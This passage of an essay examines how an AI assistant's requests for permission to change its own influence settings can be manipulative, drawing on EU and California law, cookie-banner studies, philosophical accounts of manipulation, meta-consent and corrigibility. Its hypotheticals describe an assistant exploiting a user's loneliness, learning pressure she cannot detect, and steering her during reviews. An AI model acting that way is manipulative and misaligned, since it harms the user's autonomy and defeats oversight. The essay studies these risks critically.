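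Enforcement was also slow. The CNIL inspected Shein's site in August 2023 and announced the fine two years later. An assistant that changed the wording of its requests every week would have used about a hundred versions in that time.

### Laws against manipulative design

California's privacy law states in its definition of consent that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent." Closing a piece of content or accepting broad terms of use that mix data collection with unrelated matters doesn't count as consent either. The January 2026 version of the state's regulations requires that the more private option take no longer to reach than the less private one. A company's intent is relevant but doesn't decide whether a design is a dark pattern. This definition of consent applies less often than it would in Europe, because California usually lets companies sell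 an adult's data until the person objects.

Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act is broader. It has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, and it forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It also lets the European Commission issue guidelines on particular practices, including asking people again after they have chosen. But it doesn't apply to practices covered by the data protection regulation or by consumer law on unfair practices. It may not apply to a private chat with an assistant either, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public.

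The EU's AI Act comes closest to Hannah's case because it is about influence. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behavior, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The early draft named only subliminal techniques. In *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) pointed out that scientists usually call a stimulus subliminal only if a person doesn't notice perceiving it, and that under this definition the ban would have missed most of the worrying cases. For example, it would have missed Uber's messages telling drivers who wanted to stop work that they were only a few dollars short of an arbitrary target, because the drivers could read them.

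Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, objected to another part of the draft, which protected vulnerable people only on the basis of group traits such as age and disability. AI systems can find weaknesses specific to one person. The final Act adds a person's social or economic situation to the list, but a lonely week alone still does not put Hannah in a protected group.

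The Act's introduction makes an exception that resembles the permission rule. The ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation that follows medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. A therapist may therefore use methods on a consenting patient that might otherwise look manipulative. But the therapist must also follow professional standards that neither of them wrote for that treatment. Hannah's switches have no such standards unless somebody writes them.

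The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act against dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalization. Its work program scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and the European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text. A separate proposal from November 2025, the Digital Omnibus, would change the rules on cookies. Sites would have to let users refuse with a single click, and could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. If an assistant had to follow that rule, Hannah would need to refuse a switch about twice a year instead of every week.

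### What designers do next

*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,579 websites in December 2024 and compared the results with earlier surveys. Two surveys from 2019 found preselected options on about half of banners. By 2022, after the *Planet49* ruling, a survey found them on fewer than 2 percent, and they were still that rare in 2024. Buttons for refusing everything also became much more common. In a group of German websites, the share of banners with both "accept" and "reject" on the first page rose from 15 to 48 percent between 2021 and 2022, around the time of the first French fines for making refusal take extra clicks. Grossman and colleagues found both buttons on 61 percent of banners on EU websites. The surveys covered different sites, so the size of these changes is uncertain,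 but their direction is clear.

Companies also turned to methods that no ruling had banned. Grossman and colleagues used a computer vision model to estimate which button on a screen attracts the most attention. Of 894 banners that otherwise followed the rules, 38 percent made "accept" clearly more prominent than the other buttons through color, size or position. Websites in the EU, where enforcement is stricter, were about 48 percent more likely to do this than websites elsewhere.

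This may still be an improvement, since highlighting "accept" changed very few answers in the banner experiments. A ban that makes companies replace a strong technique with a weak one achieves most of its purpose, even if the new banners look just as pushy.

Paywalls, which make visitors either allow cookies or pay for a subscription, are more worrying because the price puts pressure on visitors even when the two buttons are equal. Grossman and colleagues found them on 6.3 percent of EU websites, compared with 0.7 percent in the first study of the practice. In *Cookie regulation* (2025), the CNIL notes that making access depend on cookies is a growing practice and is not illegal in itself, provided that the alternatives are balanced and consent is free.

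If the law prevents the company behind Hannah's assistant from hiding the "no" button, the company can have the assistant persuade her instead, an option website owners lack. A rule that covered only screens could therefore push the company toward a method that is probably stronger than hiding the button.

### Influence on the people who write the rules

An outside rule stops the regress only if the rule itself doesn't need Hannah's permission. It seems not to need it, because its authority comes from legislatures and courts, as with the rules of contract and medical consent. Someone could challenge that authority, but they would be disputing its political legitimacy, not whether Hannah had agreed to be asked.

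The causal version of the regress is harder to stop, because companies try to influence lawmakers too. Huawei Technologies funded the paper in which Bermúdez and colleagues proposed a way to interpret the draft ban in the AI Act. One of their requirements was that a good definition should not burden companies excessively. They also argued for a wider definition than the narrow scientific one, so the funding doesn't show that their advice was biased. But it is a small example of how a company can take part in discussions about rules that will bind it.

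Lawmakers also choose defaults. Until 2009, European law required only that people be able to refuse cookies. Legislators then changed the wording to require consent. The Digital Omnibus would partly reverse that change. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, people would probably no longer be able to refuse cookies that a website uses only for its own aggregated statistics.

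Even so, a company has much less control over a law than over its own consent screen. To shape the law, it has to compete with other companies, consumer groups and regulators, mostly in public and over several years, and a court may overrule the result, as happened to the Frankfurt decision on ticked boxes. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the process is still influenceable, but it would be very hard for a single assistant to rig.

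It would be a more lasting problem if assistants changed what the public regards as acceptable. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) imagines an AI system that persuades its users that covert influence and attempts to induce mistakes are legitimate persuasion. Klenk argues that regulators should not rewrite their whole theory of manipulation in response. This seems right, but regulators then need a theory that doesn't depend entirely on what users currently think.

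### Three requests

The permission rule was supposed to make such a theory unnecessary. To see whether the laws can do without one, suppose the company wants Hannah to turn on "encourage longer use" and could get her answer under three different conditions:

- Hidden refusal: the screen has a large "yes" button, and "no" is behind a link to the settings.
- Frightening label: a regulator makes the company put two equal buttons under a true sentence in red, "Some people become dependent on products like this."
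- Friendly timing: on an evening when Hannah mentions that nobody has called all week, the assistant warmly suggests that she turn the switch on so that it can check in with her more often.

Most people would object to the hidden button and accept the label, but they would disagree with one another about the suggestion. These judgments are hard to derive from the main accounts of manipulation.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions, often by exploiting a weakness. Under Robert Noggle's trickery account, a manipulator intends to make someone believe, want or feel something she shouldn't. Under Klenk's indifference account, influence is manipulative if the influencer aims to have an effect and the choice of method isn't explained by an aim of showing the person her reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe four features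 that a definition might use, without offering one themselves: whether the system gains from the influence, whether it reliably acts to bring the influence about, whether the person is unaware of the influence, and whether it harms her.

| Account | Hidden refusal | Frightening label | Friendly timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulative only if she doesn't notice | Not manipulative | Depends on whether the timing must be open |
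| Trickery | Manipulative if someone meant to mislead her | Not manipulative if the fear fits the risk | Unclear, because the AI may have no intentions |
| Indifference | Manipulative | Depends on why the regulator chose it | Depends on why the assistant chose that evening |
| Four features | Clear gain; the rest varies | No gain for the company, and nothing covert | Clear gain; intent and harm disputed |

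The hidden button is a hard case for the accounts that seem to fit it best. Klenk mentions subscriptions that are deliberately tiresome to cancel, whose victims often know exactly what the company is doing. If Hannah sees that "no" is hidden and gives up, the influence is no longer covert. Carroll and colleagues would then call it coercion, because they think a person is coerced when she is aware of an influence but doesn't assent to it. The trickery account may not cover a screen that software chose because it got the most permissions, since perhaps nobody meant to mislead her. Klenk's account does cover this case, because hiding a button does nothing to show Hannah a reason for saying yes.

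Cohen's discussion of tobacco warnings supports the usual view of frightening labels. Following the philosopher Radim Bělohrad, Cohen argues that what matters is whether those trying to influence people hide that intention. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet works on the emotions, but every smoker can see that the government wants them to quit. Cohen contrasts this with a tobacco company that pays social media personalities to include its products in their posts.

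An open and truthful request can still mislead. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes. The sentence about dependence could mislead Hannah in the same way if the risk were one in a million. Under Klenk's indifference account, the regulator's motive matters too. If officials tested twenty true sentences and printed the one that produced the most refusals, without asking which best helped people understand the risk, the label would count as manipulative. This result is uncomfortable but useful, because it holds the outsiders who design the request to the same standard as the company. Klenk allows that manipulation for a good cause, such as public health, may sometimes be justified.

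The friendly suggestion is the hardest case. Hannah knows the assistant is asking her to turn the switch on, so on Cohen's view its intention is open, but she doesn't know that it may have waited for an evening when she was lonely. If the hidden-influence account covers timing, the company could avoid the charge of manipulation by having the assistant add, "I'm mentioning this because you sound lonely." But Bermúdez and colleagues note that people who know about a nudge may still respond to it. Klenk adds that defining manipulation as hidden puts some of the burden on victims to get better at spotting it.

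Klenk suggests comparing what a system did with what it would have done if its aim had been to show the person her reasons. The larger the difference, the stronger the evidence of manipulation. An assistant with that aim might also have mentioned Hannah's loneliness, since company is a reason to talk. But it would probably have reminded her that she wanted to spend more evenings with her sister, and it might have waited until Sunday morning to ask. Someone still has to say what a good presentation of her reasons would include, which Klenk concedes needs more work. All text from generative AI might also count as manipulative, because the models aren't built to reveal reasons.

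Klenk's criterion is still the most useful of these accounts for requests for permission. An auditor can ask what the company trained or tested the assistant to achieve, and doesn't have to find an intention inside the assistant. The permission rule already requires a similar judgment about whether the system chose a message for its likely effect. Under Klenk's criterion, the auditor would also ask whether showing Hannah her reasons explains that choice.

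### Lists for screens and lists for conversations

For requests made on a screen, regulators can largely rely on a list of banned designs instead of any of these accounts, because a screen has a limited number of parts. Pre-ticked boxes, for example, nearly disappeared from European websites even though philosophers still disagreed about what manipulation is.

Some entries on such a list need interpretation. *Dark Patterns and the Legal Requirements of Consent Banners* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2021) uses five categories of dark pattern: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference, and forced action. It defines obstruction partly by the designer's intent to dissuade, but a regulator can replace that test with a limit on clicks. Sneaking means hiding or delaying relevant information, and a regulator can't determine what is relevant to Hannah simply by counting. A regulator could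 still require websites to disclose a fixed set of facts, as the Court did in *Planet49* when it held that they must tell users how long cookies last and whether third parties can access them.

Manipulative remarks are much harder to list, because the same words can be manipulative in one exchange and harmless in another. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which may be a guilt trip or an ordinary reminder. If the assistant tells Hannah "you can always turn it off again", it may be giving her useful information or getting her to dismiss a doubt she ought to consider. A list could ban "exploiting loneliness", but people would then disagree about what counts as exploiting.

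Ordinary legal tests don't help much either. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that courts can't sensibly ask how a reasonable person would respond to a message aimed at one individual at a particular moment. Companies that produce so many different messages may not be able to reconstruct what each customer saw.

The objection has limits, because a regulator can list some features of a conversation without interpreting its words. A rule could allow an assistant one request per switch every six months, limit each request to two sentences, and ban requests in any session where the user has mentioned being lonely or in pain. A casual "I guess so" would count only after the user confirmed it on a fixed screen. Regulators could also forbid companies from training or tuning their assistants on how often users grant permissions. This rule follows from the indifference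 account, but an inspector could check it by examining the training process instead of judging each message.

These limits would probably prevent much steering. They would also block some helpful requests, since an evening when Hannah's back hurts may be the best time to suggest exercise. An assistant could still learn to steer her while following them. If the company trained it on users' general satisfaction, it might learn that people rate it more highly when it makes them feel that only it understands them. It could make Hannah feel this way for weeks without mentioning a switch, then ask in two polite sentences on a day when she hadn't complained about anything.

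A regulator who objected to that would have to explain what was wrong with the earlier conversations, and so define manipulation at least in part. The permission rule therefore still needs a definition, though people may have to apply it less often, because fixed limits can settle the easy cases and a court can examine the others after a complaint. Nobody would have to classify every message. But the court would have to decide how far back a request begins. If the assistant talked to Hannah about her empty evenings for a month before it mentioned "encourage longer use", those conversations may be the most important part of the request.

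## Independent custodians, one-time choices and fixed limits

Regulators would have less need to judge the assistant's conversations if those conversations had less effect on Hannah's settings. Someone other than the assistant could ask her for permission, she could decide in advance how anyone may ask, or there could be some limits that nobody can waive. A looser arrangement would let the assistant keep asking but make it easy for her to revisit any answer. People have tried or proposed versions of all four, mostly for data rather than influence.

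### Letting the browser ask

A web browser is a natural custodian because a person visits every website through it. Global Privacy Control is a browser setting that asks each site not to sell or share the visitor's data. She sets it once, and no website decides how the choice is presented to her. IAPP's *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU?* reports that California, Colorado, Connecticut and several other US states have adopted it, and that at least 385,000 websites have implemented it.

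California already required websites to obey such signals, but it didn't require browser makers to offer them, according to the law firm BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act Will Impact the AdTech Ecosystem* (2025). The Opt Me Out Act, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires browsers to include a setting that sends them from January 1, 2027. It covers every browser, on phones as well as computers, according to *California's Opt Me Out Act* (2026) by CalPrivacy, the state privacy agency. Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025) quotes the requirement that the setting be easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure." But the Act doesn't require browsers to turn the setting on. If a browser comes with it off, a user who never opens the menu sends no refusal, so companies may go on selling her data.

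The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal was broader. Its Article 88b would have required websites to accept automated signals that give or refuse consent, and to respect them instead of asking again, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, deleted the article. Its negotiating position of October 21, 2026 also shortens the time websites must wait before asking again after a refusal, from the six months the Commission proposed to four, as Rijo reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, so the automated signals could still return in the negotiations that follow.

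Hannah's phone could do the same job. During setup, before she has used any assistant, it would show her the four kinds of influence and store her answers, which every assistant she installs would have to follow. The company behind her assistant would no longer choose the wording, the buttons or when she is asked, and an auditor would have one screen to inspect instead of thousands of conversations. In the estimates for cookies, a browser-level choice was valuable mainly because it saved time. Hannah would benefit more from not being asked by the company that profits when she agrees.

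Global Privacy Control, an existing browser signal, can carry only a refusal, whereas Hannah's phone would have to record a yes to exercise and a no to politics. Browsers also can't make websites obey the signal. Google, which makes the Chrome browser, argues in a paper against Article 88b that a browser can only send a signal, because it can't see what a website does on its own servers. Under the text of California's law in GovBuddy's *AB 566*, a browser maker that offers the setting isn't liable when a business ignores the signal.

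Limits on influence would be even harder for the phone to enforce. To tell whether a message about the local election belonged under "challenge political views", it would have to read the conversation and determine why the assistant wrote the message. So the phone could request and store Hannah's authorizations, but someone with access to the assistant would have to enforce them.

### A custodian with a business of its own

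Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to get permission through an Apple pop-up before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. In March 2025 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million over this system. Its *Targeted advertising* (2025) finds that Apple's rules for combining the various pop-ups undermined the system's neutrality and harmed app publishers. Users could refuse tracking once but had to confirm their consent twice, according to TechRadar's *Apple fined over €150 million in France for discriminatory consent practices*, and Apple didn't ask users of its own apps for consent until a later version of the iPhone's software.

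The Autorité de la concurrence objected to how Apple pursued the system's basic aim, not to the aim itself. Apple has appealed, and a Paris court had not yet ruled on the merits in April 2026, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

If the French authority is right, Apple steered people toward refusing permission to other companies. A phone maker with its own assistant could do the same to Hannah by making rival assistants get each permission from her twice, while its own assistant doesn't have to ask. She might then give the rivals fewer permissions than she wants to, while the phone maker's assistant has more than she ever considered.

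Google argues that asking centrally also changes the answers. It reports that around 70 percent of people accept on European websites, while 13 percent accept Apple's tracking request and 25 percent accept a differently worded request for Apple's own personalized advertising. Google concludes that people refuse mainly because the question is detached from any website they trust. That is probably true of some people, but the device and the company asking also differ between these cases, and many European websites have banners that favor acceptance. The figures for Apple are uncertain too, since Farronato and colleagues put acceptance of its tracking request at around 44 percent in 2024.

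Google's paper also cites a forecast that browser-level consent would cut consent rates by 60 to 65 percent. That would reduce a 70 percent rate to about 25 to 28 percent, close to the rate for Apple's own advertising request. The forecast draws on Apple's experience, so it isn't independent evidence that the same thing would happen in browsers.

The privacy campaign group noyb gives almost the opposite account, saying that only about 3 to 10 percent of people want companies to track them and that hidden buttons and pre-ticked boxes raise consent to as much as 90 percent. It also points out that the Commission's proposal allowed people to consent to individual websites and exempted media companies. Neither side's figures can show what people would choose on a neutral screen, if such a screen is possible.

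Still, Hannah has some reason to take Google's objection seriously. When she sets up her phone, she has never used the assistant, so she can only guess what its encouragement would be like.

The assistant can still influence the custodian's record through Hannah. Google expects that some websites would respond to browser-level consent by refusing entry to visitors until they change their browser settings. Hannah's assistant could tell her that it would plan her training much better if she opened her phone's settings and turned on "encourage longer use". Unless the rules treat that remark as a request for permission, the company can use its old method again, with only a few extra taps.

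A custodian that depends on a law also depends on lawmakers. Both noyb and the IAPP article attribute the loss of Article 88b to industry lobbying, although it is hard to know how much the lobbying mattered. BEUC's *Consumer concerns on Digital Omnibus* (2026), a letter from the European consumer organization, had urged governments to keep the signals as one of the few real simplifications for consumers. The media company Bertelsmann's paper, *Digital Omnibus*, warned that the proposals could create new digital gatekeepers. Bertelsmann has an obvious interest in saying so, but the French case against Apple suggests the worry is reasonable.

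### Deciding in advance how to be asked

Repeated requests are a problem in medical research too. If researchers ask patients about every study that might use their health records, patients may start answering out of habit. But asking once for all future studies means patients have to agree to research that nobody has planned yet. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm propose meta-consent, in which each person decides how researchers should ask them in future.

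*Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (Ploug and Holm, 2017) describes four options. A person can require a separate request for each study, agree to broad categories of research, agree to everything, or refuse everything. She chooses separately for different types of data and research, so she might let public researchers use her records freely but require a commercial laboratory to ask every time. She can change these choices whenever she wants, and the system should regularly remind her to review them.

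They tested the idea with a phone app in Denmark. Of the 1,000 adults they invited, 221 completed it, half of them in under four and a half minutes. For private commercial research, 62 percent wanted to be asked every time and 15 percent gave permission for everything. For public research, the figures were 30 and 45 percent. So people didn't just give the same answer to every question. 89 percent thought it important for citizens to have such choices. However, the users were somewhat better educated than the average Dane, and the study recorded only whether they felt they understood the options.

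On Hannah's page, "suggest changes to these settings" is already a crude form of meta-consent, but one switch covers every kind of request. When she turned it on in January, she may have been thinking of exercise, but it also let the assistant bring up longer use in March. With separate choices, she could have allowed suggestions about exercise at any time, about politics twice a year, and about longer use never. The March request would then have broken the rule, and the gradual expansion would probably have stopped at exercise.

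Someone still has to ask Hannah how she wants to be asked for permission, and the design of that screen could also influence her answer. The Danish app showed users an estimate of how far their choices would limit research. The estimate was relevant, but it may also have encouraged them to agree. Hannah's company could show her a similar estimate of how many features she would lose, and could choose which features to count.

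Meta-consent therefore moves the regress up one level. This can help if Hannah makes decisions at the higher level rarely and when she is calm. An assistant that may ask every week can choose among 52 evenings a year, whereas a yearly review on a fixed date gives it one occasion that it can't choose. But a steered answer at the higher level does more damage, because it governs every request below it. The move is worthwhile only if someone can protect the yearly review better than the weekly requests, perhaps by having a custodian run it and barring the assistant from discussing the subject for some time beforehand.

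The permission rule must also cover people who never answer. In Denmark, most of those invited never completed the app. Silence would have to mean that the assistant may not ask, because otherwise the people who paid the least attention would receive the most requests.

The philosopher Neil Manson objected to meta-consent in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2019. He argued that offering the extra choice has drawbacks and that broad consent is already morally acceptable, so a biobank, which stores samples for research, need not offer anything more. Ploug and Holm replied that Manson's account of the drawbacks was incomplete and that the case for broad consent relied on an analogy that misrepresents how biobanks work. They maintained that meta-consent suits biobank research better and lets people make autonomous choices. Manson still disagreed and replied again in 2020. *Value-based Consent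 Model*, which builds on Ploug and Holm's idea, cites that reply as one of several challenges to the claim that current consent models preserve people's autonomy.

Manson's argument about acceptability is weaker for Hannah than for a biobank donor, because a biobank with broad consent doesn't talk to the donor every evening and has little opportunity to change what the donor wants. Manson's argument about the burden of meta-consent applies to Hannah more easily. Four kinds of influence with four ways of asking already give her sixteen boxes to consider, and if she gets bored halfway through, she may start answering out of habit, which meta-consent was supposed to prevent.

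### Permissions that nobody can give

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to run their own lives as long as they don't harm others, but he made an exception for anyone who wants to sell himself into slavery. He reasoned that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, which this choice would end, so the principle of freedom cannot require that he "should be free not to be free".

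None of Hannah's four switches comes close to slavery, because she can turn each of them off again. Mill's reasoning would apply better to a fifth switch, "let the assistant manage these settings for me", if the assistant could then refuse to hand back control. This supports a narrow limit, that Hannah can't authorize anyone to stop her from withdrawing any permission she has given.

Joel Feinberg later suggested another reason not to enforce slavery contracts. It is so hard to establish that a person chose slavery voluntarily, and a mistake would be so serious, that the law may presume he didn't. The consent settings raise a similar difficulty, since a stored "on" doesn't show how Hannah came to choose it. But a mistake about a running reminder would be much less serious, so Feinberg's reason would hardly justify forbidding one.

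Mill also cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts involving personal relations or services should bind people only for a limited time. Hannah's authorizations could expire too. If "encourage longer use" lapsed after six months, a single persuasive argument could not keep it on indefinitely. But the company would then have a reason to ask her to renew it, so the limits on requests would have to cover renewals too.

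### Changing the rule about changes

Suppose every switch on the page takes seven days to turn on but turns off at once. If Hannah can cancel the delay immediately, it protects her very little, because the assistant can persuade her on a single lonely evening to cancel it and then turn on a switch. The delay also has to apply to its own removal, so that the two steps take at least a week and she has time to reconsider.

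Legal theorists have a similar puzzle about whether a constitution's amendment procedure can be used to replace itself. Section 88 of the Danish constitution, for example, sets out an amendment procedure that includes a referendum. In 1969 the legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that section 88 alone can't justify using this procedure to replace section 88 with something easier. The justification would start from the premise that only the section 88 procedure can change the constitution and end by accepting a different procedure, so the conclusion would contradict the premise. Ross proposed that a more basic, unwritten rule lies behind section 88. This rule, which nobody can amend, requires people to obey the authority that section 88 sets up until that authority appoints a successor.

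Peter Suber took a different view in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). Legal systems do change their own amendment clauses, and he argued that these changes can be valid because people accept them, even if they can't be derived logically from the old rules. Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which players take turns changing the rules. Some rules start out protected, but players can vote to remove a rule's protection and then repeal the rule like any other.

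Hannah's acceptance is a poor foundation for her page, because the assistant may have produced that acceptance. A constitutional amendment needs the support of a parliament and a large part of the public, while the assistant has to persuade only Hannah. Ross's solution is closer to what an engineer could build. The seven-day delay could be part of the phone's software or required by law, with no setting that removes it. That stops the regress, but someone other than Hannah then decides how long the delay is.

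A delay can greatly reduce the assistant's chance of success if Hannah has to confirm her choice when the delay ends. In the earlier example, she would agree to a suggestion one time in ten, which gave the assistant an 88 percent chance of success over twenty attempts. If she has to agree again a week later, with the same one-in-ten chance, each attempt succeeds one time in a hundred, and the chance of success over twenty attempts falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. With a four-month wait after every refusal, as in the Council's cookie text, twenty attempts would take more than six years.

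That calculation assumes the two answers are independent, which they wouldn't be if the assistant spent the week defending the first one. The assistant would have to leave the subject alone until the week was over. Even then, the delay protects Hannah mainly against passing moods. If the assistant has persuaded her gradually over several months, she will probably say yes both times.

The French competition authority criticized Apple for a similar asymmetry, in which refusing took one step and agreeing took two. Its complaint was about competition, but Hannah's delay would apply to every assistant, including the phone maker's. Still, a company could fairly say that the rule isn't neutral. The defense, as for keeping switches off by default, is that a mistaken yes is harder to reverse than a mistaken no.

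### Protection against oneself

People sometimes ask for limits that they can't lift. Gamblers put themselves on exclusion lists so that casinos will turn them away. Some people with bipolar disorder sign directives asking their doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they object at the time. The best argument for letting people bind their future selves this way is that they have been in that state before and know they regret what they choose in it.

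Hannah has no such experience in January because she has never spent a year talking with an assistant, so she can't predict from memory that she will regret what she wants in June. Her year-long lock on "challenge political views" had this problem, because it would have held even if she had changed her mind without the assistant's help.

A seven-day delay would have made her wait a week in that case, and the lock could have made her wait most of a year. Delays therefore seem better than locks for the four switches. Limits she can't waive make more sense for the few things that keep her other choices reversible, such as her power to withdraw a permission and the delay itself.

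Some fixed limits would go further than this. For example, if nobody could waive a ban on permission requests when a user mentions pain, the ban would apply even to a marathon runner with sore legs, although it was meant for other people.

### Room to change one's mind

In *Consent across power differentials*, Kumar objects to treating consent as a single discussion that ends in an agreement, because respecting someone also means giving them recourse and room to change their mind, including about things they could not have foreseen. Kumar suspects the only real solution may be to reduce the difference in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly. But the unequal parties would first have to work out together how to make those decisions, which leads back to the same regress, and Kumar leaves the problem open.

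For Hannah, continuous consent might mean a monthly review. The assistant would show her what it had done under each permission, and she could turn off any of them, ask for an explanation or complain to someone outside the company. If she had agreed to "encourage longer use" in March, she would see in April how many evenings she had spent chatting. By then she would know what the permission was like in practice, which she couldn't have learned from a setup screen.

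Health researchers call a similar arrangement dynamic consent. Phuyal et al. (2026) list difficulties including consent fatigue and the work of passing a withdrawal on to every system that holds the data. They conclude that dynamic consent can't be a universal solution but can improve transparency and trust alongside institutional safeguards.

A monthly review would also give Hannah's assistant another chance to influence her. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that an AI system can't read the validity of consent from a sensor. To check whether it has misled someone, it would need a long dialogue with that person. If the assistant conducts that dialogue with Hannah, it can reassure her that everything is fine.

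A commenter on Kumar's post wrote that powerful people find it hard to avoid sycophants even when they want to, because the sycophants only have to learn not to seem sycophantic. If Hannah tells her assistant that she dislikes pressure, and the company trains it on her approval, it may learn to apply pressure that she doesn't recognize. Another commenter mentioned bosses who have relationships with their employees, where power over a career affects a part of life in which it doesn't belong. Hannah's trust in her assistant's running advice could similarly affect her political decisions.

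### Whether a wiser assistant should need to ask

One of Kumar's commenters questioned whether consent should always be required, since it presupposes that a person is the best available judge of her own good. The commenter wrote that this is almost always true between adults but might be false if the person had a far more intelligent assistant that really cared about her. In the commenter's view, such an assistant should let her decide whatever she can understand and wants to decide, but on other matters may steer her toward what she would agree to if she were as capable as it is, much as a babysitter distracts a baby from danger.

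This is persuasive for the baby. For Hannah, it assumes that the assistant already wants what is good for her, but the permission rule exists because she can't be sure of that. It also relies on an answer nobody can observe, as the counterfactual method does, so a company could defend almost any influence by saying a wiser Hannah would have agreed to it.

Abram Demski's 2019 post *Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?* explores having an AI system respect people's autonomy and seek their informed consent to its help, instead of working out what they value and pursuing it. Even if the system correctly predicted that Hannah would be happier running, it would still have to ask her. This gives her a say that the commenter's proposal does not. But it requires a kind of consent that the system can't produce simply by being persuasive, and Kumar's babysitter example shows how hard that is to specify.

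### Whether small mistakes correct themselves

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano gives a more hopeful reason to rely on continuing correction. He argues that a system doesn't have to understand people's wishes perfectly at the start. If it is roughly right, it will recognize that they want to find and fix its mistakes, so it will help them, and it should improve over time. He compares the acceptable starting points to a broad basin of attraction, a region from which everything moves toward the same place.

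If Hannah's assistant were like this, it might tell her in April that she had turned on "encourage longer use" on a lonely evening and suggest she reconsider it on Sunday. An assistant that maximizes points from permissions would never remind her. So Christiano's argument isn't reassuring when a company trains its assistant to collect permissions, because that assistant doesn't start out roughly right.

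Even a well-meaning assistant could have a problem if its mistakes change what Hannah wants. Suppose it sends her a reminders a week and she wants h. Each month, her complaints close a share c of the gap between the two numbers, while she gets used to the reminders and her own wish moves toward them by a share s of the gap:

a′ = a − c(a − h)

h′ = h + s(a − h)

The gap shrinks to 1 − c − s of its size each month. The two numbers eventually meet at

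h₀ + (a₀ − h₀) · s/(c + s),

where a₀ and h₀ are the starting values.

Suppose Hannah wants two reminders a week in January and the assistant sends seven. If c is 0.4 and s is 0.1, they end up at three reminders, and the assistant has done most of the adjusting. If c is 0.1 and s is 0.4, they end up at six, and Hannah has done most of it. In both of these invented cases, the gap halves every month and her complaints decline at the same rate. An auditor who saw only the complaints would think the assistant had corrected itself equally well both times. To tell the cases apart, the auditor would need to know how many reminders Hannah wanted in January, and whether she now wants more because running has been good for her or because she has stopped noticing the reminders.
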